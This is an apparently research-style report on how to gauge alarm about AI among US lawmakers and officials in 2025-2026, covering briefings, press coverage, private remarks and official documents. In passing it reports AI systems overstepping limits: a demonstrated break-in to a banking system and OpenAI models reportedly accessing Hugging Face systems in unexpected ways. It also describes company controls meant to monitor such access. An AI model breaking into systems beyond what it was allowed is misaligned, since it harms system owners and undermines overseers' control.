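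In June, Garbarino saw a demonstration meant to show that Mythos, then Anthropic's most advanced AI system, could both attack and defend. Anthropic told Mythos to break into a banking system and withdraw money. It did so, then found and repaired the flaw it had used. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," Garbarino told Punchbowl News, as quoted in The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026). He wanted Congress to act but said, "I don't know what the answer is."

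Garbarino added that 95 percent of his colleagues did not understand what was going on with AI. He had not measured this and may have meant only "nearly all". If he was even roughly right, many members of Congress had no settled opinion on advanced AI for a researcher to find.

The organizer of a private briefing decides what its audience hears, so a senator who attends meetings held by different organizers could come away with very different impressions of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to ban superintelligence, planned a briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were to include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about AI (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). OpenAI told Roll Call that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in the weeks before Hawley's hearing.

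### ControlAI's meetings in the UK and the US

The most detailed account of private meetings comes from ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Most of its evidence is from the United Kingdom. Leticia García Martínez delivered the British briefings and describes more than 70 of them in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). One in three of the lawmakers she met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly.

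This result is more useful than a quotation from someone leaving a demonstration because it includes the people who did not sign. It still does not apply to Parliament as a whole, because García Martínez started with politicians who were already interested in AI, although she later wrote to others, and everyone in her sample had agreed to a meeting.

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that by February 2026 García Martínez had given introductory briefings to 126 British parliamentarians, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and that more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the campaign. Some of those supporters may never have had a briefing from her, because others heard about the campaign from colleagues who supported it or from members of the public who emailed them. The figures therefore don't show that about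 80 percent of those briefed signed up.

The campaign statement also leaves some doubt about what its supporters believe. It first says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company leaders have called for action on the risk of extinction, which a politician could accept without agreeing with them. Supporters also endorse the statement's own claim that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but it gives no date or probability.

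ControlAI has published much less about its meetings in the United States. It says on its American web page that it has briefed "over 100 members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025, and elsewhere on the page it describes the same work as "100+ briefings". Neither figure separates members from aides, so they don't show how many members were briefed. The page also doesn't give the share who agreed with ControlAI or took any action.

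There is no good reason to estimate the number of alarmed members of Congress from the British one-in-three rate, which would give about 178. The British politicians were not a random sample even of their own legislatures, and American members faced different pressures, including a president who opposed strict regulation and AI companies that were spending heavily on elections.

### Explaining a strong reaction

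When a member of Congress calls a demonstration scary, you can't tell from the quotation alone whether the member was already alarmed about AI, was affected only temporarily by the demonstration, or was being polite to the person who gave it.

García Martínez writes that parliamentarians seldom tell a visitor that an idea is stupid or that the meeting was a waste of time, so she looks at whether they act, for example by introducing her to a colleague or sponsoring an event. Politeness is probably a bigger problem in private meetings than in comments to reporters after a demonstration. Garbarino, for example, could have thanked Anthropic without telling Punchbowl News that its model was scary.

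Asking the same question several times would help separate the explanations. If a member rates the danger from AI at 3 out of 10 a week before a demonstration, 8 immediately afterwards and 4 three months later, most of the increase was temporary. If the ratings are 8, 8 and 8, the member already had a settled view. If they are 3, 8 and 8, the demonstration seems to have changed the member's mind, and the new view deserves as much weight as a long-held one.

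Detecting politeness requires someone other than the presenter to ask members how alarmed they are. A member who rates their alarm at 8 when Anthropic asks and at 3 when an independent interviewer asks the same afternoon was probably being courteous to Anthropic. Another test is how the member responds to a presenter with the opposite message. A member who finds ControlAI's warnings compelling one day and an industry lobbyist's reassurances equally compelling the next is being polite and has no clear view.

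Nobody has published repeated ratings like these for members of Congress, but their later behaviour is a partial substitute. In June 2025, Moran raised the danger of AI doing its own research. He then signed the House letter on AI and cybersecurity, and by July 2026 he was backing a bill that would let regulators order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). Politeness to the witnesses at one hearing would not easily explain all of this.

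Hawley had announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design the day before his own hearing, so the testimony cannot have persuaded him. Garbarino was already holding private roundtables with technology executives before he saw Mythos, and he supported a proposed federal framework for AI afterwards. His record suggests a lasting interest in AI, particularly its misuse, but not necessarily that he ranked it above terrorism or China.

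In Britain, at least two of the eleven members of Parliament who sponsored an amendment on catastrophic AI risk had earlier supported ControlAI's campaign, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Sponsoring an amendment took more commitment than supporting a statement, and it shows that some supporters were still concerned after the meeting. It does not show whether the supporters who did nothing further were still concerned, since they may have lost interest or never had a suitable opportunity to act.

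### Reaching members who have said nothing

Briefings are useful as evidence mainly because they reach people who are missing from every count of public statements. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians in her first set of meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI. Few of them would have given a speech on superintelligence that a researcher could score. Once someone explained the subject and asked for their support, many were willing to take a position.

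When ControlAI showed its statement to several British politicians and aides, they said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians later did. Those parliamentarians might not have raised the concern unprompted. Some members of Congress who have been silent on the subject may also be willing to sign such a statement if asked.

Private meetings can also reveal why people are not alarmed. One British parliamentarian told ControlAI that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. An aide said that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Seeing a more capable model might change the aide's mind, but the parliamentarian might need to see a board fail first. A researcher working from public statements would probably have recorded both people as having said nothing on the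 subject.

Public statements are also an incomplete guide to alarm because people who attend classified briefings cannot repeat what they heard. An aide who was badly frightened by Anthropic's briefing in April, for example, could not have told a reporter exactly why. The companies that gave the briefings and the officials who attended may therefore know more than any outside researcher about how worried Congress is, but they also have their own reasons to describe those reactions in a particular way.

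## What press accounts and private remarks can show

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a news site called Senator Bernie Sanders "one of the few lawmakers sounding the alarm". Two days later, Axios ran a headline describing Congress as "gripped by AI panic". Both descriptions could be right, because a few dozen worried members are enough for a news story but are a small share of Congress. Press accounts and private remarks are good evidence of what particular people think but poor evidence of how many others agree, mainly because readers seldom learn how many people a reporter or lobbyist spoke to.

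### The week after Coxon's warning

Common Dreams, the progressive site that singled out Sanders, reported that critics thought lawmakers were "completely out to lunch" on AI. One critic, the journalist David Sirota, expected Congress to do nothing. Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, thought members should drop everything else to find out what the AI companies were seeing, but added that "they won't".

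The next day, Rozen's Reuters article *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described a broader reaction than earlier warnings from AI company staff had produced, with comments from lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI. Solender then wrote about the panic for Axios, and on 15 September an AFP report published by eNCA described growing alarm and splits within both parties.

Part of the difference is timing, since few members had said anything by 9 September. But most of it comes from the word "dozens", Solender's figure for how many members had called for urgent action. Dozens could mean 24 to 99 people, or 4 to 19 percent of the 535 voting members. If the number was 40, Congress would have seemed frantic to a reporter who talked to those members and sleepy to one who waited for the other 495 to act.

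Reports from the following week also differed. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate, while PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the industry's warnings as meeting "political intransigence". Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, thought the chance to act before the midterms was almost gone, though a few senators were still trying. These reports don't conflict, because individual members can be willing to act while the leaders who control the schedule are not.

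Solender, Rozen and eNCA together name 17 members of Congress (3 percent) who wanted some kind of response: 12 Democrats, four Republicans and Sanders, an independent. The table lists each member once, under the main request these articles mention.

| What they wanted | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Sanders, Casar | – |
| Require a "kill switch" | Lieu | – |
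| Pass a law on catastrophic risks | – | Cruz |
| Create a select committee or hold a special session | Gallego | Luna |
| Get a classified briefing or answers from OpenAI | Schumer, Blumenthal | Hawley |
| Let AI flourish, with careful policy on its risks | – | Moran |
| Act or write new rules, with no measure specified | Jeffries, Kelly, Landsman, Morelle, Murphy, Murray, Olszewski | – |

None of the 17 gave a probability of catastrophe or a date for one in these articles. Joe Morelle came closest to ranking AI against other issues when he said it should be "one of our top priorities in the next Congress". Greg Landsman compared AI with the national debt, but only to say AI would be easier to fix. So the list shows who wanted something done about AI, but many of the people on it may not be alarmed in the full sense.

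The party balance of the people named is also an unreliable guide to how worried each party is. Rozen writes that Democrats led the calls for new rules and that fewer Republicans joined them, but she names four of each. That is reasonable in a news story, which has to show the range of people reacting, but a reader who took her examples as a sample would conclude that the parties were equally worried.

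### Republicans who doubted the companies

The House was in recess during the week of Coxon's warning, so many of the first reactions were posts on X, letters and television appearances by members who had chosen to speak. Once Congress was back, reporters could question members in the corridors. A Raw Story reporter approached the Republican senators Ted Cruz, Rick Scott and Ted Budd this way for *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), and all three were suspicious of the AI companies.

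Cruz thought much of what the companies were saying looked like "rent-seeking", by which he meant asking for rules that would lock out competitors. Scott had met businesses like that as governor of Florida. Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they planned to sell. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) reports that two House Republicans, Troy Downing and Brad Knott, made similar remarks to Fox News Digital. In October, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach" before the company's share sale, according to *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026).

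Not all six can be counted as unworried about AI. Downing said there was "a false sense of urgency", which is a view about the danger itself. But Budd wanted the companies to concentrate their engineering on safety, and two weeks earlier Cruz had pointed on television to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". A senator can think a company is exaggerating a danger for profit and still consider it serious. The suspicion of a profit motive also fits some warnings better than others. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic when he resigned, so it is hard to see how he stood to profit.

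Five days before its article about Republicans scoffing at the warnings, Raw Story published *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), which reported nearly the opposite. It summarises interviews by the television network MS NOW in which more than a dozen Republicans said they took the risks seriously. President Trump had just called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and Senator Thom Tillis said, "It's not a hoax."

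Congress has about 270 Republicans, so a dozen is around 4 percent of them and the six sceptics are about 2 percent. To estimate the whole party's views from either group, a reader would need to know how many Republicans the reporters approached and how many walked past without answering.

Congressman Ralph Norman appears in both kinds of story. He told MS NOW that he didn't see the concerns as a hoax, which helped to illustrate a Republican revolt. When Fox asked whether Congress should act before the end of the year, he replied, "It's too complex a subject," which helped to illustrate Republican caution. The two answers are consistent, but what he seemed to believe depended on the question he was asked.

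### Anonymous sources

The senior Democrat who told Solender that Coxon was wrong added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. But the lawmaker also supported creating a select committee on AI, saying it "would be a waste" for their own staff to learn a great deal about the subject when the new panel could "do that work for me".

Counting support for a select committee as a sign of alarm would have misclassified the anonymous Democrat, who wanted the committee partly in order to think about AI less. Ruben Gallego, who proposed such a committee, was by contrast calling for action in response to the warnings. Opposition is no easier to interpret. Some members privately disliked the idea because the panel might take business from their own committees.

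Anonymity makes this account more believable in one way, because a Democrat had little to gain by privately claiming to be unconcerned in a week when Democrats were competing to sound concerned. The account is therefore decent evidence that at least one senior Democrat was less worried than the party's public statements suggested.

Readers can't compare an anonymous remark with the lawmaker's record, or check in a year whether the lawmaker has changed their mind. They also can't tell whether "a senior Democrat" in one article is the same person as "a senior Democrat" in another, so three such quotations could all come from one person.

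The problem is worse for the executive branch, where speaking under one's own name is riskier. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which retells another outlet's report, describes an administration "quietly" splitting over whether to rein in AI. Such a split matters for policy if the people on each side are powerful, but it is very weak evidence of how many officials are alarmed, because one person on each side is enough for a split.

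### How a remark becomes a mood

Suppose Karen Doyle, the hypothetical defence official who is alarmed only about the race with China, tells a friend at an AI safety group that she is losing sleep over AI. The friend assumes she means AI escaping human control, and tells a reporter that people at the Pentagon are getting scared. The reporter checks this with a lobbyist, who agrees because Doyle said the same thing to them. The reporter then writes that fear of superintelligence is spreading among defence officials, and another site publishes a summary of the article.

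A reader now has two articles based on two sources, but both trace back to one official, who has no such fear. Nobody lied, but Doyle's friend lost track of which danger she meant, and the reporter couldn't have known that both sources had been talking to the same person.

Real articles pass through similar chains, though they usually credit the original source. Prior relied on Fox, and Raw Story relied on MS NOW. The Reuters article appeared on the sites of a Canadian business channel and an American radio station. Political Wire's *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (2026) quotes an Axios report that "even pro-AI government officials and lawmakers" wished AI company founders would keep quiet and build their products safely. The quoted passage doesn't name or count these officials and lawmakers. A researcher who collects headlines should trace each one to the original interviews and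 count those.

Think tanks and campaigners also describe the mood among policymakers, but they have their own views about what it should be. R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, reported in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) that fear had dominated the debate in 2023 and that the race with China had since become Congress's main concern about AI. It illustrated the change by contrasting two Senate hearings held two years apart. The same summer, Transformer wrote that Washington was starting to take AGI seriously. The June 2025 hearing on China and AI could support either account.

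### The dispute over funded staff

A mood can also seem widespread because the people describing it belong to the same network. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, published around the end of 2023, reported this accusation against effective altruists in Washington. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of them believe AI could end humanity.

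Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the movement's causes, was paying for AI and biosecurity staff in congressional offices, including all three of the Senate offices that Chuck Schumer had chosen to help him investigate AI. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico that this network was skewing how policymakers talked about AI safety. One said that lawmakers were coming to focus on extinction because they kept hearing about it, and that Washington had skipped the research into whether there is a risk.

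If the critics were right, the AI specialists in ten congressional offices might all say they were worried. But if all ten had come through the same programme, their answers would be weak evidence that Congress as a whole was worried, because they would be closer to one opinion than to ten independent ones.

Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that a broad set of experts now recognised these risks, including people building the technology. He said the experts' disagreement was real and his group had "no desire to paper over it". Samuel Hammond, an economist allied with the movement, insisted its members sincerely believed what they said. He in turn called the critics part of "an ecosystem of astroturfed activists", meaning a paid campaign posing as a popular one.

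Berger and Hammond answered the charge of bad faith well, but the critics' point about counting applies even if everyone involved is sincere. Ten people who learned their views in the same place have not reached ten independent judgments, and the same is true of any network of critics.

Several critics asked for anonymity because the same funders supported their work. They risked their income by talking, which makes it more likely that they believed what they said. They could still have been wrong about what members of Congress thought, and the members Politico quoted disagreed widely with each other.

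- Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, was more terrified than hopeful about AI.
- Valerie Foushee, a House Democrat, called the existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction".
- Cory Booker, a Democratic senator, had some concern about a "Terminator nightmare" but thought that the AI already in use was the more immediate issue.
- Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, lay awake over AI-assisted biological warfare, but would not put significant brakes on American companies while Chinese ones raced ahead.

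Rounds had two AI aides paid for by Open Philanthropy and leading AI companies. They may have caused his fear, or he may have taken them on because he was already afraid. Comparing his statements before and after they arrived, or comparing him with similar senators who had no such aides, would help show which. Politico's article documents the money and the placements well, but it makes neither comparison, so how much the network influenced members of Congress remains unknown.

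One of the anonymous researchers also doubted that the influence lasted. The researcher said a visitor could wow a policymaker with frightening claims for two meetings, but without something to do about the problem, "it falls off their mind". This describes private indifference, and it would apply to many subjects besides AI.

### Worried in private

People who campaign on AI risk sometimes say that officials are much more worried than they let on. Two ideas from social science describe how that could happen.

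The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term preference falsification in 1987 and developed the idea in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). It means expressing a view other than one's real one because of social pressure. For example, a senator might fear superintelligence but tell reporters that it is hype, or have little interest in it but express great fear on television.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group hold a view but each wrongly thinks that the others disagree. The psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport used the term in *Students' Attitudes* (1931), a study of students at Syracuse University. For example, 30 of a party's 50 senators might be worried about AI when only three have said so. Each of the other 27 sees only three worried colleagues and decides to keep quiet, which helps convince the others that few senators in the party are worried.

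In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to stop the development of superintelligence, describes a dinner he attended with an elected official. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

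The story is good evidence that this can happen, and it shows both the advocates and the official holding back. It is little help in estimating how often this happens. The official is unnamed, and Soares told the story to persuade people that speaking openly works. An official who accepts a dinner invitation from people worried about AI is also more likely than most to share their worry.

Officials who are worried about AI have plausible reasons to keep quiet. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, argues that politicians in both parties were afraid to cross the AI industry even though their voters wanted them to. But an official who isn't worried about AI would also be quiet.

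A lunch on 15 September 2026 shows how hard it is to tell why senators say little about AI. Republican senators met to discuss policy a week after Coxon's warning and a day after Trump's post about a hoax. Several said afterwards that the group had not discussed AI regulation in depth, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). That same week, two Republican senators, Tillis and John Kennedy, told MS NOW that they took the danger seriously. Other senators may have shared their concern but each thought it would be unwelcome at the lunch, or most of them may have had more pressing business. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, pointed to other legislation when he explained why he didn't expect a vote on AI.

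A researcher could separate these explanations by asking each senator, in confidence, how worried they are and how many of their colleagues they think are worried. If 60 percent are worried but the typical guess is 20 percent, the group shows pluralistic ignorance. Without answers like these, nothing officials do can count against the claim that they secretly agree, because even silence can be explained as alarm they are afraid to voice. The private remarks on record also point in different directions. Soares's official was more worried than the guests expected, but Solender's Democrat was less worried than the party sounded.

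### Five alarmed contacts

Suppose an advocate in Washington knows five national-security officials well, and all five are alarmed about AI. How much can we infer from this about other national-security officials?

If half of all officials are alarmed, the chance that five chosen at random would all be alarmed is 1 in 32 (½ to the fifth power). If a tenth are alarmed, the chance is 1 in 100,000. That result is 3,125 times more likely if half are alarmed, so if the advocate had met the five at random, their alarm would be close to conclusive evidence that the share is half rather than a tenth.

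But advocates don't meet officials at random. Alarmed officials go to their events, answer their emails and introduce them to like-minded colleagues. Say that an alarmed official is 20 times likelier to become a contact than one who isn't alarmed. If *p* is the share of officials who are alarmed, then:

- chance that a contact is alarmed = 20*p* ÷ (20*p* + 1 − *p*)

If alarmed officials are 20 times as likely as others to be among a person's contacts, and a tenth of all officials are alarmed, then 69 percent of that person's official contacts would be expected to be alarmed (2 ÷ 2.9). If half of all officials are alarmed, the expected share is 95 percent. Five alarmed contacts out of five would therefore be unsurprising if half of officials are alarmed, and not very strange if only a tenth are.

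| How much likelier the advocate is to meet an alarmed official | Contacts alarmed if half of officials are | Contacts alarmed if a tenth are | Support for "half" over "a tenth" from five out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% | 10% | 3,125 to 1 |
| 20 times | 95% | 69% | About 5 to 1 |
| 200 times | 99.5% | 96% | About 1.2 to 1 |

Someone who initially thought "a tenth" was ten times as probable as "half" should end up favouring "half" by about 300 to 1 if the contacts were random. With the 20-fold selection effect, they should still favour "a tenth", but only by 2 to 1.

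Contacts who aren't alarmed are much more informative under the 20-fold effect. If four of the five contacts were alarmed and one was not, random contacts would still favour "half" over "a tenth" by about 350 to 1. With the 20-fold effect, the same result would favour "a tenth" by nearly 2 to 1, because an advocate who mostly meets alarmed people should rarely meet anyone else if half of all officials are alarmed.

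The figure of 20 is invented. Nobody knows the real one, which will differ between a campaigner against superintelligence, a defence contractor and a reporter who covers Congress. An industry lobbyist whose five contacts all think the danger is overblown has the same problem in reverse. More contacts would help if they were independent, but five officials who know one another may have talked each other into the same opinion.

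### Remarks that deserve more weight

Some informal evidence is still useful, provided that a researcher uses it to learn about the speaker and not about Congress as a whole.

The best-known remarks are those that go against the speaker's interest. Kennedy, a Republican, told MS NOW about "the Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species and "no longer work for us". He was clearly expressing concern about loss of control, in the same week that his party's president called such fears a hoax.

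A researcher has to work out the speaker's interests. Tillis was retiring, so he had less to fear from Trump than a senator seeking re-election. Kevin Cramer, another Republican senator, called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". With an election seven weeks away, some Republicans may have thought that agreeing with the president was the riskier choice. Cramer's remark is also about public opinion, so it doesn't show whether he was worried himself.

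Named sources are more useful than anonymous ones, even when they say less. A reader can find Norman and Cruz in both the worried stories and the sceptical ones, and avoid counting them twice, only because they spoke under their own names. A name also lets a researcher look up what the person said years earlier.

Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the kill switch bill, for example, told Politico in late 2023 that he wasn't sure AI posed the sort of threats that campaigners described, though he believed they were sincere. *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026), published by his office, quotes him in July 2026 saying that he was "still freaked out by AI" and that it had sped up more than he had thought possible. The word "still" suggests that he had long been uneasy, rather than newly alarmed. AI's unexpected speed is a more specific reason for concern than most members give.

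Cruz's change is harder to interpret. During the Biden administration, he dismissed "Terminator-style fearmongering" in *AI has opportunity to improve lives* and said that AI "is not a murderous robot". By September 2026, he was promoting legislation on catastrophic risks while accusing the companies of wanting to shut out competitors. He may have become more afraid of AI, or he may have kept his old opinion and decided that, as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, he needed to offer his own bill.

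## What official documents and legislation reveal about priorities

The US government's official documents on AI in 2026 were mostly about winning the AI race and stopping hackers. They contained little about AI acting outside human control until the autumn, when six companies promised the White House that they would monitor whether their models were accessing systems they shouldn't. In Congress, 11 members led the main efforts to control advanced AI, and none of the three major proposals to regulate it had become law by early December. These records are good evidence of what institutions had decided to do, but weaker evidence of what the people inside them believed.

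### The annual threat assessment

Since 2021, a law has required the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress a yearly assessment of threats to the United States. Analysts across the intelligence agencies contribute to it, the director's office coordinates the wording, and agency heads answer questions about it in public hearings. The office's press release, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), presents the latest edition as the work of the whole intelligence community.

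Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, summarised the intelligence agencies' collective judgment for the House intelligence committee on 19 March 2026. She said her statement "does not represent my personal views or opinions" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*), so she may have disagreed with parts of it.

Gabbard explained that the order of topics followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, so it isn't the analysts' ranking either. She began with migration and drug cartels, then covered terrorism, missiles, cyberattacks and the Arctic before AI. Read as a ranking of the agencies' worries, this order would put Russian bases in the Arctic above AI, and AI above a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

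About 200 words of the statement, less than a tenth, are about AI. They touch on all three concerns.

- Misuse: AI will probably make cyberattacks faster and more effective. In August 2025, attackers used an AI tool to extort money from governments, health services and religious institutions.
- Race: China is the most capable competitor and aims to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030.
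- Loss of control: people must remain in control of AI, including "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

Gabbard introduced the judgment about China with "the IC assesses", the usual phrase for a finding that the agencies have agreed on. She didn't use the phrase in the sentence about control, but she also left it out of other sentences, so its absence is only weak evidence that the agencies had not studied the question closely.

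According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies gave AI far more prominence in their 2026 threat assessment than in 2024 or 2025. The headline describes AI as a top threat, but according to the article, the agencies treated it as something that makes other threats worse, not as a separate threat alongside China or terrorism. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads the same assessment as a sign that Washington now sees technology as a contest between great powers, but neither source ranks AI among the threats.

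Defense One also noted that the 2026 assessment and the Senate hearing on it hardly mentioned AI-generated disinformation or election interference, which intelligence leaders had discussed at length in 2024. Over those two years, Republicans and the Trump administration had closed down efforts to fight misinformation.

About half of the practitioners in IST's survey, which began a few weeks later, put disinformation among their top three threats from AI. The comparison is rough because most of those people had never worked for an intelligence agency, but it suggests that a subject can disappear from an official document while many officials still worry about it.

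### The Pentagon's strategy and the president's memorandum

The strongest official statement of concern about an AI race is the AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent to senior Pentagon leaders on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). It uses the word "race" five times, though the unclassified text never mentions China. Hegseth wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any rule not required by law.

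In one sentence, Hegseth seems to compare two of the three concerns directly, saying that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intended. If Hegseth meant this, he had considered the danger of AI that doesn't do what people want and decided that falling behind was worse. But officials also use "alignment" to mean getting every office to agree on a plan. The memo does not define the word, and the sentence comes in a paragraph about speed, just before an order to measure how quickly projects deploy AI. On that reading, Hegseth was objecting to the time spent getting offices to agree, and said nothing about loss of control. Neither reading suggests that he was alarmed about loss of control.

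President Trump's memorandum of 5 June is harder to classify. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he ordered defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to ensure it was "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He told agencies to prioritise research on controllability, which he defined as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary.

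Part of the control Trump wanted here was control over suppliers. In the same paragraph, he told agencies to ensure that no company could switch off or secretly alter an AI system that US forces depend on. Without that context, his words could be mistaken for concern about losing control of AI. He also told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise intelligence on foreign AI that could threaten the United States. He ordered common testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risks, but no study of whether American systems might escape human control.

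Two articles compare the memorandum with different earlier policies and reach nearly opposite conclusions. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) compares it with President Biden's policy, which it replaced, and describes a decisive shift towards fast adoption. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) starts from the free hand Trump had given AI companies when he took office, and takes the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of a more careful approach. Both can be right, but a researcher who coded the memorandum as "worried" or "unworried" would have to pick one of these baselines, and that choice would determine the coding.

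### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the executive-branch document that comes closest to addressing the loss-of-control concern. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

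On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, gives the dates.

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the Accord.

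The controls are supposed to monitor the alignment of models and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". "Alignment" clearly has its technical meaning here, and unexpected access fairly describes what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July. The Pentagon may have dismissed this problem in January, but by December the White House was asking companies to hire people to watch for it.

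The Accord's controls deal with models that break into computers, which had already happened several times. Policymakers could support the change without believing that AI could kill everyone, an idea that Trump had called a hoax two weeks before he signed.

The Accord is also fairly weak evidence of alarm, because signing it required little sacrifice. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies will pay for the auditors and face no penalty for missing the dates. Trump did give up a little by signing, because he had just told the public that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed.

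### The reported request to pause cryptography research

The administration's request that AI companies pause some of their research is a better signal, if the reports are correct. At least three companies had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, that they were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that this "spooked" the agency and that the administration asked the companies to pause. It is unclear whether they all did.

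This administration wanted American companies to move as quickly as possible. Asking them to slow down, even in one field, meant giving up some of that speed, so the request is better evidence of its priorities than a speech about the dangers of AI would be.

The request reveals only a narrow kind of alarm. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption, which is a concern about both misuse and an AI race. It isn't a concern about losing control of AI, because a model that finds a weakness in a code at a researcher's request is under control. VandeHei also doesn't say how many officials were worried. Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters, and a request like this could come from a handful of them.

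The agency has since disputed accounts of a request to pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). VandeHei attributes the request to "the Trump administration", so another office could have made it. The White House said that the companies' discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Officials have a good reason to say this whether or not they are worried, since a panic about online banking would itself do damage.

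VandeHei's broader claim, which matters more for measuring alarm, is that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

Other parts of the record are not public either. Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for his memorandum. LaCasse reports that in August the White House shared details of a voluntary security framework with a handful of technology companies but did not publish them. More than two dozen advocates asked to see the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get it.

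Published documents are a selected sample of what officials write. If the administration prefers to sound confident in public and discuss its fears in private, the published record will make officials seem less alarmed than they are. The record could also make officials seem more alarmed than they are, because an agency that wants a bigger budget has a reason to publish its fears.

### Whose opinion a document records

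Hegseth's strategy gave every military department, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three AI projects to speed up. Suppose Karen Doyle, the hypothetical defence official who is alarmed only about the race with China, wrote one reply, and a colleague alarmed about superintelligence wrote another. Both would have named three projects because they were ordered to, and a reader could not tell which official had written which reply.

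Staff draft official documents to reflect what their superiors have decided. Other offices then ask for changes, and the final text contains what nobody with a veto objected to. Strong fears held by a minority are usually among the first things removed.

Some intelligence documents record disagreement. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, saying that the evidence did not make a compelling case. Readers of the estimate could see that one agency disagreed, but not how many analysts in the other agencies had doubts. Gabbard's statement on AI contained no such dissents.

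Interviews and speeches by serving leaders are less heavily edited, but the leaders still speak for their institutions. Most of what they said about AI in 2026 was about misuse. In June, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called the weaponisation of AI models concerning (Stassis, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, 2026). In October, Jay Clayton, who by then had Gabbard's old job, warned that AI was increasing the risks to the country's digital infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure*, 2026).

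Concerns about loss of control met more resistance. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) describes a senior official disputing the warning within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) contrasts lawmakers who wanted strict rules with Pentagon officials who dismissed predictions of catastrophe.

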